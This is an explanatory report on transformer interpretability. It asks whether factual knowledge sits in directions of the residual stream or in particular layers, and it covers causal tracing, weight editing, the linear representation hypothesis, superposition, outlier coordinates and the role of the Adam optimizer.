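# Does a transformer's knowledge sit in directions of the residual stream or in particular layers?

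## The residual stream and the question of where knowledge sits

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers. These models take in text and return a probability for every word that might come next. They keep a long list of numbers for each word of the text and add to those numbers in a fixed series of steps, called layers. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Each layer also has its own trained numbers.

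A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" has, in some sense, learned where the tower stands. Interpretability researchers write a fact like this as a triple of subject, relation and object (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Some think the fact sits in particular layers, while others think it sits in a direction of the residual stream, which belongs to no single layer.

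### One prompt through the model

Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenizers often split uncommon names, but here we can safely treat each of the six words in the prompt as one token.

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds a vector of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while many later models encode position in the attention step instead. This gives six vectors, one per token, and each is the start of that token's stream.

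The layers then add to these vectors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for each token as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward sublayer, or MLP. Neither sublayer replaces the old vector. Applying the formula from the first layer to the last, L, gives

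h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

GPT-2 small has twelve layers with two sublayers each, so its final vector is the starting vector plus 24 sublayer outputs. As Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, this sum is exact. The input to any component therefore splits completely into contributions from identifiable earlier components.

Tokens affect one another only through attention. Each attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, twelve in GPT-2 small. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) break a head's work into steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For the token "in", the head computes a score for "in" and for every token before it, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, weights the results by the shares, and adds their sum to the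 stream of "in". A head that gives a large share to "Tower" thus copies part of the "Tower" vector to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "Tower" contains nothing from the later words "is located in". If the model retrieves information about the tower at that position, it does so before the text has specified which property of the tower matters.

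The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Its first matrix compares the vector with one stored pattern per neuron, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer. A nonlinear function then suppresses most of the poor matches. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up these vectors, each scaled by how strongly its neuron responded. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of notes for a university course, describes the input patterns as pattern detectors. In the simplest case, one neuron would respond to the vector that "Eiffel Tower" produces and would add a vector that favours "Paris".

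After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the prediction is correct, "Paris" has the highest probability.

The formula leaves out two details. Each sublayer normalizes the vector before using it, which among other things divides it by a measure of its size. A contribution of fixed length therefore becomes smaller in the sublayer's input as other contributions make the whole vector longer. Models also differ in how they arrange the sublayers within a layer. In GPT-2 the MLP receives the vector after attention has added to it, while in GPT-J and the Pythia models both sublayers start from the same vector and run in parallel. The sum has the same form in both designs, but in the parallel one an MLP cannot use what attention adds in the same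 layer.

Because the readout is linear apart from a final normalization, Ferrando and colleagues can split the score of "Paris" into one term per component. The largest terms may not show where the fact is located, because a large term may only be offsetting another. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across eighteen models, the terms that lowered the predicted token's score added up to a median of seven times the net score, so most of the sum cancels.

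### Coordinates, directions and projections

A residual stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Each axis is a direction, but most directions involve many coordinates at once.

An example with two coordinates shows the difference. Suppose a token's vector is (2, 1) and u is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the vector onto u measures how much of the vector lies along u, and is calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A second direction, v = (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to u, and the projection onto v is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.

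If a layer now adds three units along u, which means adding (1.8, 2.4), the vector becomes (3.8, 3.4). Both coordinates have changed. The projection onto u has risen from 2 to 5, but the projection onto v is still 1. A later component that responds only to v would get the same input as before, while one that responds to u would get a much larger input. A component writes to the stream by adding a vector in this way, and reads from it by responding to the stream's projection onto one or more directions.

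Two directions interfere unless they are at right angles. For example, adding one unit along the first axis would raise the projection onto u by 0.6 and onto v by 0.8. A space with d coordinates has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. Models appear to get around this limit by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

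As the example shows, "a dimension of the residual stream" can mean either a coordinate, such as the 447th number in the list, or a direction, such as u. The stream's additive design does not favour the coordinates. If we rotated the whole space and made the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would have different coordinates but identical outputs. Whether training still gives some coordinates a special role is an empirical question.

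Weights and activations are also easy to confuse. Weights are the numbers learned in training, including the embedding table, the matrices inside heads and MLPs, and the unembedding, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a given prompt, including every stream vector, and they disappear when the computation is over. The stream therefore cannot store anything from one prompt to the next, so any knowledge the model keeps between prompts must be in the weights.

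A direction in the residual stream involves both weights and activations. An MLP neuron's output vector is part of the weights, so the neuron writes along the same direction for every input. A particular stream vector's component along that direction is an activation that depends on the input.

### The stream as a communication channel

The idea that components read from and write to a shared stream comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The stream only holds the sum of what is written to it and does no processing. All communication between layers goes through it.

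A layer can therefore respond directly to a much earlier one. For example, layer 2's output is still a term in the sum when layer 20 reads it. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection with virtual weights, the product of the matrix the earlier layer writes with and the matrix the later layer reads with. The product describes how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one's output, although the model doesn't contain it as a separate matrix. The sum doesn't record which layer added each term, so three units along u have the same effect on a later layer whichever layer added them.

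The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so components can use different parts of it. A head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, a small subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations), and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. Information stays in its subspace unless a later layer removes it. A component removes information by addition too. If the stream's projection onto a direction u is 5, the component reads that value and writes −5 along u.

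Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be scarce. One MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension that can carry their results. They saw hints that some components free up space. Some neurons have output vectors that point nearly opposite to their input patterns, as they would if they were deleting information from the stream. They noted that such neurons might delete information only under certain conditions.

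The framework had little evidence behind it when it appeared. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" worked out the details only for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many researchers look for facts there. The additive structure follows from the architecture, so it also holds for larger models of the same design, but how those models use it has to be tested by experiment.

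Two preprints from 2026 supply some of the missing measurements. Wang computed how much the directions one component writes to overlap with the directions a later component reads from, for every such pair in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. In untrained models, nearly all pairs overlap about as much as randomly oriented components would. In the trained models, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs differed from this chance level by more than two standard deviations. Some overlapped far more than chance, while others overlapped less, meaning that the later head reads from directions unusually close to perpendicular to those the earlier head writes to. The strongest connections in GPT-2 small tended to be long, with a median gap of five layers between the component that writes and the one that reads.

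This is roughly what Elhage and colleagues had predicted, though Wang acknowledges that the map comes from weights alone, so it shows which connections are possible, not which ones a given prompt uses. Wang also intervened on running models. In GPT-2 small, freezing the outputs of thirty heads that the map had placed in one closely connected group destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, while freezing random sets of thirty heads had little effect. In six models, deleting just two directions of the stream at the input of every layer removed 82 to 96 percent of that ability, while deleting two random directions did almost nothing. The targeted deletion also made the models far worse at predicting ordinary text, so those two directions carry a good deal besides copying.

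Oskin's results qualify the idea that information persists in the residual stream. He trained a twelve-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and measured how much of a direction written into the stream remained at the final readout. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction. A write in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths, although the figure dropped again in the top layer. Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it received, whatever the model is about to predict, so much of the writing reworks what is already in the stream. The information may survive even when its original direction is lost, since a middle layer may have read it and written the result along another direction. Addition allows a write to persist unless a later layer deletes it, but in the one model where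 Oskin measured this, early writes mostly did not survive in their original form.

Some recent models have also given up the plain sum. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) describes a design from DeepSeek that widens the stream into several parallel copies, for instance four. Each layer reads a weighted mix of the copies, and the copies also exchange content at every step. The design restricts this exchange so that it preserves the average across copies, which keeps signals from growing or fading uncontrollably over many layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this design. The Kimi team's Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, goes further by having each layer assign its own weights to the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can then ignore an earlier layer's output even though nothing has deleted it. Much of the research on stored facts studied GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2, which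 all use the plain sum, so its findings may not carry over unchanged to these newer designs.

### Two answers to where the fact is

The best-known argument that knowledge sits in particular layers comes from Meng and colleagues. They used causal tracing, a method that damages a prompt and then restores single activations to see which ones bring the answer back. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers are decisive when the model processes the last token of the subject, which is "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. On their account, the fact is stored in the weights of those MLPs, which respond to the vector for "Eiffel Tower" by adding properties of the tower to the stream. Attention in higher layers later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

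The second answer starts from the heads that read the stream. Suppose later heads pick up the tower's location by reading the stream at "Tower" along a certain direction. Then the model answers "Paris" because the stream has the right content along that direction when those heads read it. One MLP might have written that content, or five might have written a fifth each. Which layer writes it in a given trained model would be a detail of how training went.

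The two answers conflict less than they first seem to. The residual stream keeps nothing between prompts, so even if knowledge sits in its directions, weights somewhere must still write "Paris" when "Eiffel Tower" comes in. And Meng and colleagues describe the outputs of middle MLPs as accumulating in the stream, and conjectured that any one of those MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The answers differ on how much the choice of layer matters. A researcher who finds the layers involved in a fact learns where to intervene if the fact depends on machinery particular to those layers, but learns much less if it depends on a direction that many layers can write.

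Researchers can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP, and the edit works at many different layers. If the fact were stored in a few particular layers, it would be hard to explain why editing the others works.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) offers a tentative explanation for the puzzle: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer might simply override what other layers contribute to the residual stream. The paper also notes a difficulty with this explanation. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had leaned towards the view that it matters little, citing evidence that layers can trade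 places with little change in behaviour.

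## What the hypothesis claims and what it predicts

No single well-known paper seems to state that a model's knowledge sits in directions of the residual stream and not in layers. The claim combines three ideas with separate histories: the view of the stream as a shared channel, the linear representation hypothesis (that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations), and the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many layers can store a given fact and some happen to do so.

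Some of these ideas could be true without the others. Layers could pass information through the stream without representing each concept as a direction, and a concept's direction could change from layer to layer. The combined claim's predictions therefore depend on which parts we accept and how strictly we read them.

### Concepts as directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as linearly represented when the projection of the activations onto some direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting multiples of that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. If the stream has a direction for "located in Paris", the vector at "Tower" should have a large projection onto it, and subtracting the direction there should make the answer "Paris" less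 likely.

Smith (2024) distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, the network represents every concept it uses as a direction, so any residual stream vector is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the current text. In the weak form, the network represents only some concepts this way.

The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that almost nothing could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the cases it covers. They counted 16 papers that had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method. Barez and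 colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Neither form mentions depth. To say anything about directions as opposed to layers, the hypothesis needs to be more specific.

### Four versions of the claim

In the narrowest version of the hypothesis, each concept has one coordinate, so the 447th number in the stream vector might measure "located in Paris". The architecture gives little reason to expect this, since the coordinates have no special role in it compared with other directions.

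A broader version gives each concept one direction at a given depth. The coordinate version implies this one, but the reverse does not hold.

A stricter version of the hypothesis is that the same direction represents Paris at every depth. The weaker version allows different directions at different depths, such as u after layer 5 and v after layer 20. A researcher can find the direction once and use it throughout the model only if the stricter version is true.

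In the last version, the writing layer does not matter. This claim also has a loose and a strict reading. On the loose reading, many layers can each write something that makes the model answer "Paris". On the strict reading, the same vector has the same effect whichever layer adds it. The loose reading does not require a stable direction, because the direction that means "Paris" could differ from layer to layer. Hase and colleagues' suggestion fits the loose reading. An editing method that searches for a new vector at each layer can support only the loose reading, even if it succeeds at every layer.

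A few middle MLPs could store a fact and also write it along a direction in the residual stream. The direction view conflicts with the layer view only if it also claims that the direction stays the same across layers or that it doesn't matter which layer writes the fact.

### A fact involves both a direction and a layer

Concepts and facts are different kinds of thing, and part of the confusion comes from treating them as the same. "Located in Paris" is a concept that applies to the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and thousands of other subjects. If the stream has a direction for this concept, all of these subjects should have a large projection onto it, and deleting it would remove the Louvre's location as well as the tower's. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is a link specific to that subject. When the vector at "Tower" represents the Eiffel Tower, some component writes along the Paris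 direction.

The residual stream keeps nothing between prompts, so this link must be stored in the weights. Nearly all of a transformer's weights outside the embedding and unembedding tables belong to a particular layer. One layer might hold the whole link, or several might each hold part of it, so naming a direction cannot fully answer where the model stores the fact.

The editing method of Meng and colleagues makes this concrete. They treat an MLP as a store of keys and values, in which the key encodes a subject and the value encodes what the model knows about it. To insert a fact, they change one of the MLP's matrices by adding a term built from two vectors. In its simplest form, a matrix W that used to turn its input x into Wx now turns it into

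Wx + (k · x) v

Here k · x measures how well the input matches the key k, and v is the vector that the MLP writes when the match is good. Specifying the edit requires two directions, k for recognizing the subject and v for the new content, as well as the layer that holds W.

Both answers, "direction" and "layer", can therefore be right. The weights in a particular layer produce the direction that represents the fact while the model processes a prompt.

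### Room for many directions

A language model seems to represent far more people, places and properties than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where small networks learned to represent more features in a space than it had dimensions.

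Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space usually overlap very little. If we write directions as unit vectors, the overlap between two of them is the projection of one onto the other, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. To compare a random direction with a fixed one, we can choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to one, so each square is 1/d on average, and the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size.

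Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B, has a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, according to *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. Two random directions in that stream typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016, so if a layer writes one unit along the direction for "Paris", the reading along an unrelated random direction typically moves by only about 0.016 units.

These small errors add up. If 100 concepts are present at once with a strength of one unit each, and their directions are random, the errors partly cancel and the total error in any one reading is about √100/64, or 0.16. With 4,096 concepts present, the error would be about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore allows a model to represent a very large number of concepts as long as only a small fraction of them are present at any one token. Training can also improve on random directions, for example by keeping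 concepts that often appear together further apart.

Superposition explains how the direction version could be true where the coordinate version is false. If a model has more concepts than coordinates, each concept cannot have its own coordinate, and each coordinate will tend to take part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Researchers commonly support it with two observations. The first is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The second is that sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, recover millions of directions, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. But neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and dictionary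 methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

In thousands of dimensions, even random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees between two concept directions does not by itself show that the model has separated the concepts. Lee and colleagues report that this observation weakened some earlier claims that models represent independent concepts at right angles. Random directions also provide a baseline for comparisons across layers. If the direction for "Paris" after layer 5 and the one after layer 20 had a cosine of 0.016, they would be no more alike than two random directions.

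### What the theorems cover

The best-known mathematical results on linear representation come from Park and colleagues (2024). To see what they establish, it helps to start with the readout at the end of the model. Let h be the final stream vector after normalization, and let w(Paris) and w(Rome) be the unembedding vectors for the two words. The softmax function makes each word's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so

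log [ P(Paris) / P(Rome) ] = h · (w(Paris) − w(Rome))

Adding a vector v to h changes the left side by v · (w(Paris) − w(Rome)) for any prompt. At this one point in the model, reading and steering along a fixed direction are linear by construction.

Park and colleagues start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. They consider three meanings of "linear": the differences between the two words in each pair all lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. These need not involve the same direction if we measure angles in the usual way. Multiplying every final stream vector by an invertible matrix and compensating in the unembedding vectors would change the angles between concept directions without changing any prediction, so the predictions alone don't determine which directions are perpendicular.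 Park and colleagues therefore choose a different rule for computing projections, which they call the causal inner product, and show that it unifies the three notions.

They also tested the idea on Llama 2 7B and found linear representations for concepts including gender, English-to-French translation, and the relation between a country and its capital. The last is close to the kind of knowledge this report is about. Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that the softmax function and the standard training loss encourage linear structure.

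Both sets of theorems apply only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues emphasize. The proofs assume that the vector goes straight to the unembedding, but a vector in the middle of the model first passes through many more attention and MLP sublayers, which the proofs don't cover. The theorems therefore support one direction per concept at the final layer. They don't establish whether the direction is the same at other layers or whether it matters which layer writes it.

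The theory covers the last layer, but most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues review find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. They list the reason for this as an open problem.

### Why addition is not enough

Each layer adds to the residual stream, and addition is linear. Hewitt argues in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this doesn't imply that a vector added at layer 5 will carry through to layer 20.

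A late residual stream vector is the sum of all earlier outputs. If we add a vector v after layer 5, the outputs of layers 6 to 20 also change because those layers receive a different input, so the vector after layer 20 is not the old vector plus v. The difference between the new and old vectors is generally not a simple function of v, because MLPs are nonlinear, each sublayer normalizes its input, and attention may draw different information from other tokens.

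Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on all the others. If being a weighted sum were enough to make a network linear in a useful sense, every neural network would qualify. He concludes that the case for methods such as steering has to rest on experimental results rather than the architecture. Hewitt says the note does not address the linear representation hypothesis, which is an empirical claim and could still be true. He suggests that residual connections may help training find functions that work well with additive changes.

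The argument rules out a guarantee but not approximate regularities. In a residual network, v remains a term in the sum, while in a network without residual connections the next layer replaces it. Oskin found that much of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input, which suggests that layers may be closer to linear than they have to be, at least in the small model he trained. Barez and colleagues note that normalization is little more than a rescaling for a fixed input, but an intervention changes the input.

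### An example with two layers

A residual stream with two coordinates is enough to show how the layer that writes to it can matter even when the direction stays the same. In this example, the first coordinate measures how strongly the model places the Eiffel Tower in France. The second measures which city the model places it in, with positive values for Paris and negative values for Rome.

The stream starts at (1, 0). Layer 1 detects the tower and adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 2). Layer 2 computes the country by adding (3, 0) multiplied by max(0, second coordinate − 1), so it changes the stream only when the second coordinate, the evidence for Paris, is above one. Here that coordinate is 2, so the multiplier is 1 and the result is (4, 2).

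Suppose we want to change the tower's location to Rome by adding (0, −4). If we add it before layer 2, the stream becomes (1, −2). The multiplier is then max(0, −3) = 0, so layer 2 adds nothing and the final vector is (1, −2). If we add it after layer 2, the stream is already (4, 2), so the final vector is (4, −2).

A readout of the second coordinate gives −2 after either intervention, so the model outputs "Rome" each time. But the first coordinate is 1 after the early intervention and 4 after the late one. If the model outputs "France" whenever the first coordinate is above 2, the late intervention produces contradictory outputs, with the tower's city given as Rome and its country as France.

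Changing weights has the same effects. Editing layer 1 to write (0, −2) gives the same result as the early intervention, and leaving layer 1 alone but editing a third layer to write (0, −4) gives the same result as the late one. A test that checked only the city would score both edits as complete successes.

The example also illustrates Hewitt's point. If layer 1 wrote (0, 4) instead of (0, 2), the multiplier in layer 2 would be 3. Layer 2 would then add 9 instead of 3 to the first coordinate, so doubling what layer 1 writes would triple what layer 2 adds.

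In this model, "located in Paris" has the same direction at every depth. It still matters which layer writes that direction, because layer 2 reads it between the two interventions. If nothing read it until the end, the two interventions would be equivalent. More generally, writing a vector at one layer is equivalent to writing it at another only to the extent that nothing between them responds to it.

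In a real transformer, an edit at "Tower" changes the answer only if it happens before the attention heads copy the location to the end of the prompt. Edits at the subject should therefore stop working at some depth, even if the choice of layer is mostly unimportant.

### Stating the claim so that a test can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about linear representation should name four things: the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. Naming the feature precisely matters because evidence about one feature does not automatically carry over to another, even when both concern gender. One study of gender as a linear feature used word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences, including one about asking a nurse a question. Results can also depend on the data. Researchers reported that GloVe, an older system that assigns each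 word a fixed vector, solved 75 percent of the word analogies in one test with simple vector arithmetic. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent on a larger test.

They also ask researchers to say whether a claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. A representation is formed if a linear function of the activations predicts the feature with an average error below a threshold chosen in advance. It is used if changing it changes the model's output in the way the feature implies. A probe can establish formation but not use, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Establishing use requires an intervention.

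A testable claim about formation might be that, after layer 10 of GPT-J, a linear readout of the vector at the last token of a landmark's name gives the right city for at least 90 percent of landmarks not used to fit the readout. The matching claim about use would be that replacing the Paris component with the Rome component in the Eiffel Tower's vector makes the model answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is.

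Both statements include the layer, so under Lee and colleagues' rule, researchers have to test "directions, not layers" as a series of claims about different layers rather than as a single claim. To show that a direction is stable across layers, they have to use the same readout at each one. Fitting a new readout at each layer shows only that the information is available throughout.

"Localization" is similarly ambiguous. Representational localization means that the knowledge can be read from a restricted part of the model alone. Causal localization means that intervening on the activations of a restricted part changes how the model expresses the knowledge. Editable localization means that changing the weights in a restricted part changes the knowledge without changing unrelated knowledge. In the two-layer example, the second coordinate contains the location both before and after layer 2,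 but intervening on it before layer 2 affects the country differently than intervening after.

Showing that knowledge is localized in one sense does not show that it is localized in the others. Hase and colleagues found that the layers causal tracing highlights are not a useful guide to where edits work best, and concluded that results from tracing and editing bear on different questions. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adapts methods from alignment training to search for the best possible change to activations at a chosen location, and gives an example in which the evidence from such edits looks strong but localization clearly fails. To show that a location is special, researchers need to compare it with other locations under the same procedure.

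### Predictions

Being able to read a fact from the residual stream does little to settle the dispute over layers, because a fact stored in a few MLPs would also be readable there after those MLPs wrote it. It is more informative to test whether the fact's representation stays stable across layers. The most informative tests put the same content into the stream at different layers, then check both the direct answer and its consequences, such as the country.

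Because of normalization, steering experiments should adjust the vector's size to the depth. All the predictions apply only after the model has recognized the subject and before later components have read the result. Successful weight edits at many layers would not show that the original fact was spread over all of them, because each edit may override the other layers.

| Test | Version at stake | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
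|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | One direction per concept | At the chosen depth, a linear readout identifies the concept on new data, and changing the projection changes the answer | Only a nonlinear readout identifies the concept, or changing the projection has no effect on the answer |
| Stability over depth | The same direction at every depth | A readout fitted at one depth works unchanged at the others | The readout fails at other depths, although a new one fitted there succeeds |
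| Steering at any layer | The writing layer does not matter (strict reading) | The same vector, adjusted for size, has the same effect on the answer and its consequences at every layer | The effect depends on the layer, or the direct answer agrees while the consequences differ |
| Weight edits at any layer | The writing layer does not matter (loose reading for the direct answer, strict reading for consequences) | Editing any one of many layers changes the answer, and on the strict reading its consequences change equally well | Edits work only in a few particular layers, which refutes both readings, or consequences follow only from edits at some layers, which refutes the strict one |

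## Whether single coordinates of the stream carry concepts

The architecture gives no reason to expect concepts to have their own coordinates, but a few coordinates in trained models behave very differently from the rest. Researchers disagree about whether these hold knowledge.

### Rotating the stream

Suppose a component reads the stream by multiplying the vector h by a matrix A, and writes to it by adding a vector z. Let R be a rotation, which turns the whole space without changing any length or angle, and let R⁻¹ be the reverse rotation. We now replace every stream vector h with Rh, every written vector z with Rz, and every reading matrix A with AR⁻¹. Each component then receives

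(AR⁻¹)(Rh) = Ah

which is what it received before. The same holds for the unembedding matrix, so the model's probabilities don't change either.

For example, suppose a model with two coordinates represents "located in Paris" along the direction (0, 1), so the second coordinate alone measures it. For a token with the vector (2, 1), the reading is 1. If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, the direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71) and the vector becomes (0.71, 2.12). The projection is −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, which is still 1. The rotation spreads the concept across both coordinates without changing the model's answer to any prompt.

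According to *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, d, would typically leave each coordinate with only about 1/√d of a feature's size. In GPT-2 small, that is about 1/28.

RMSNorm, the normalization used in the Llama and Qwen models, complicates the argument. It divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, which respects the symmetry because rotation doesn't change the length. But it also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, and this step depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear layer always follows RMSNorm, so that layer's weight matrix can absorb the learned numbers without changing what the model computes.

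LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one. This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation that moves that direction would change what LayerNorm removes. The exception is small because that direction involves every coordinate equally.

### Coordinates that stand out

The symmetry shows that a model could work equally well in any coordinates, but not that training treats them all alike. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier and found 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers in a typical layer.

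The researchers also used kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a list of numbers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of a token's vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, so their kurtosis would also be about 3. It was far higher in the trained model. When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values do line up with the original coordinates.

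Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred coordinates, but the outliers remained. They also considered rounding error, which occurs because computers store numbers with limited precision. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, a measure of prediction error, which is evidence against this explanation.

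A further experiment used models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both performed about as well as the original, so transformers don't need special coordinates. In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. With separate rotations, the extreme values almost disappeared. The effect seems to depend on many layers using the same coordinates.

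That left Adam, a standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. If we rotate the weights, each step rotates with them. Adam instead scales the step for each weight separately, using a running average of that weight's squared gradients.

On Adam's first step, this scaling cancels the size of each gradient entry and leaves only its sign. A gradient of (3, 0.1) therefore produces a step of equal size in both coordinates. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19), and Adam again moves equally in both coordinates. But when we rotate that step back, it moves only the first coordinate, so Adam's step for the same model depends on which coordinates we use.

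Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

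Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive, but they tested only one small model, and the two algorithms differ in other ways too. A better control would be a version of Adam that uses one adaptive step size for all the weights. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, used this version to study a related symmetry inside attention heads. The query and key matrices affect a head's scores only through their product, so we can rotate both without changing what the head computes. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent and under the modified Adam, but under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent. The experiment shows that Adam's dependence on coordinates can have large effects in a transformer, though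 it didn't concern outlier coordinates.

Singh also notes that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. Even if Adam tends to line a concept up with some coordinate, the random starting weights should determine which one, so a second training run would be unlikely to use the 447th coordinate for Paris again.

### What the extreme values do

Some coordinates take extreme values only at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this for coordinates 1415 and 2533 of Llama 2 7B, where the extreme values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, while the median value in the stream was about 0.2. The extreme values appear suddenly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

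When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, and its prediction error on ordinary text rose enormously. But when they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94 percent and prediction error hardly changed.

The second test shows that a model can fail when a coordinate is deleted even if that coordinate doesn't hold knowledge. If a constant can replace the coordinate's value without hurting the model's performance, the value carries almost no information about the prompt, so it can't be how the model represents the Eiffel Tower's location.

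The constant seems to matter because a head's attention shares have to add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Massive activations draw much of the attention to their own tokens, called attention sinks, which contribute little to the head's output. When Sun and colleagues gave models extra trainable keys and values to take up this attention, the models no longer developed massive activations.

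The 2026 paper by Sun, Canziani and colleagues shows that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes these values into the stream, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In the same paper, changing the normalization suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters extra room, a protected channel used only for the answer, but the models rebuilt the same kind of outlier inside it.

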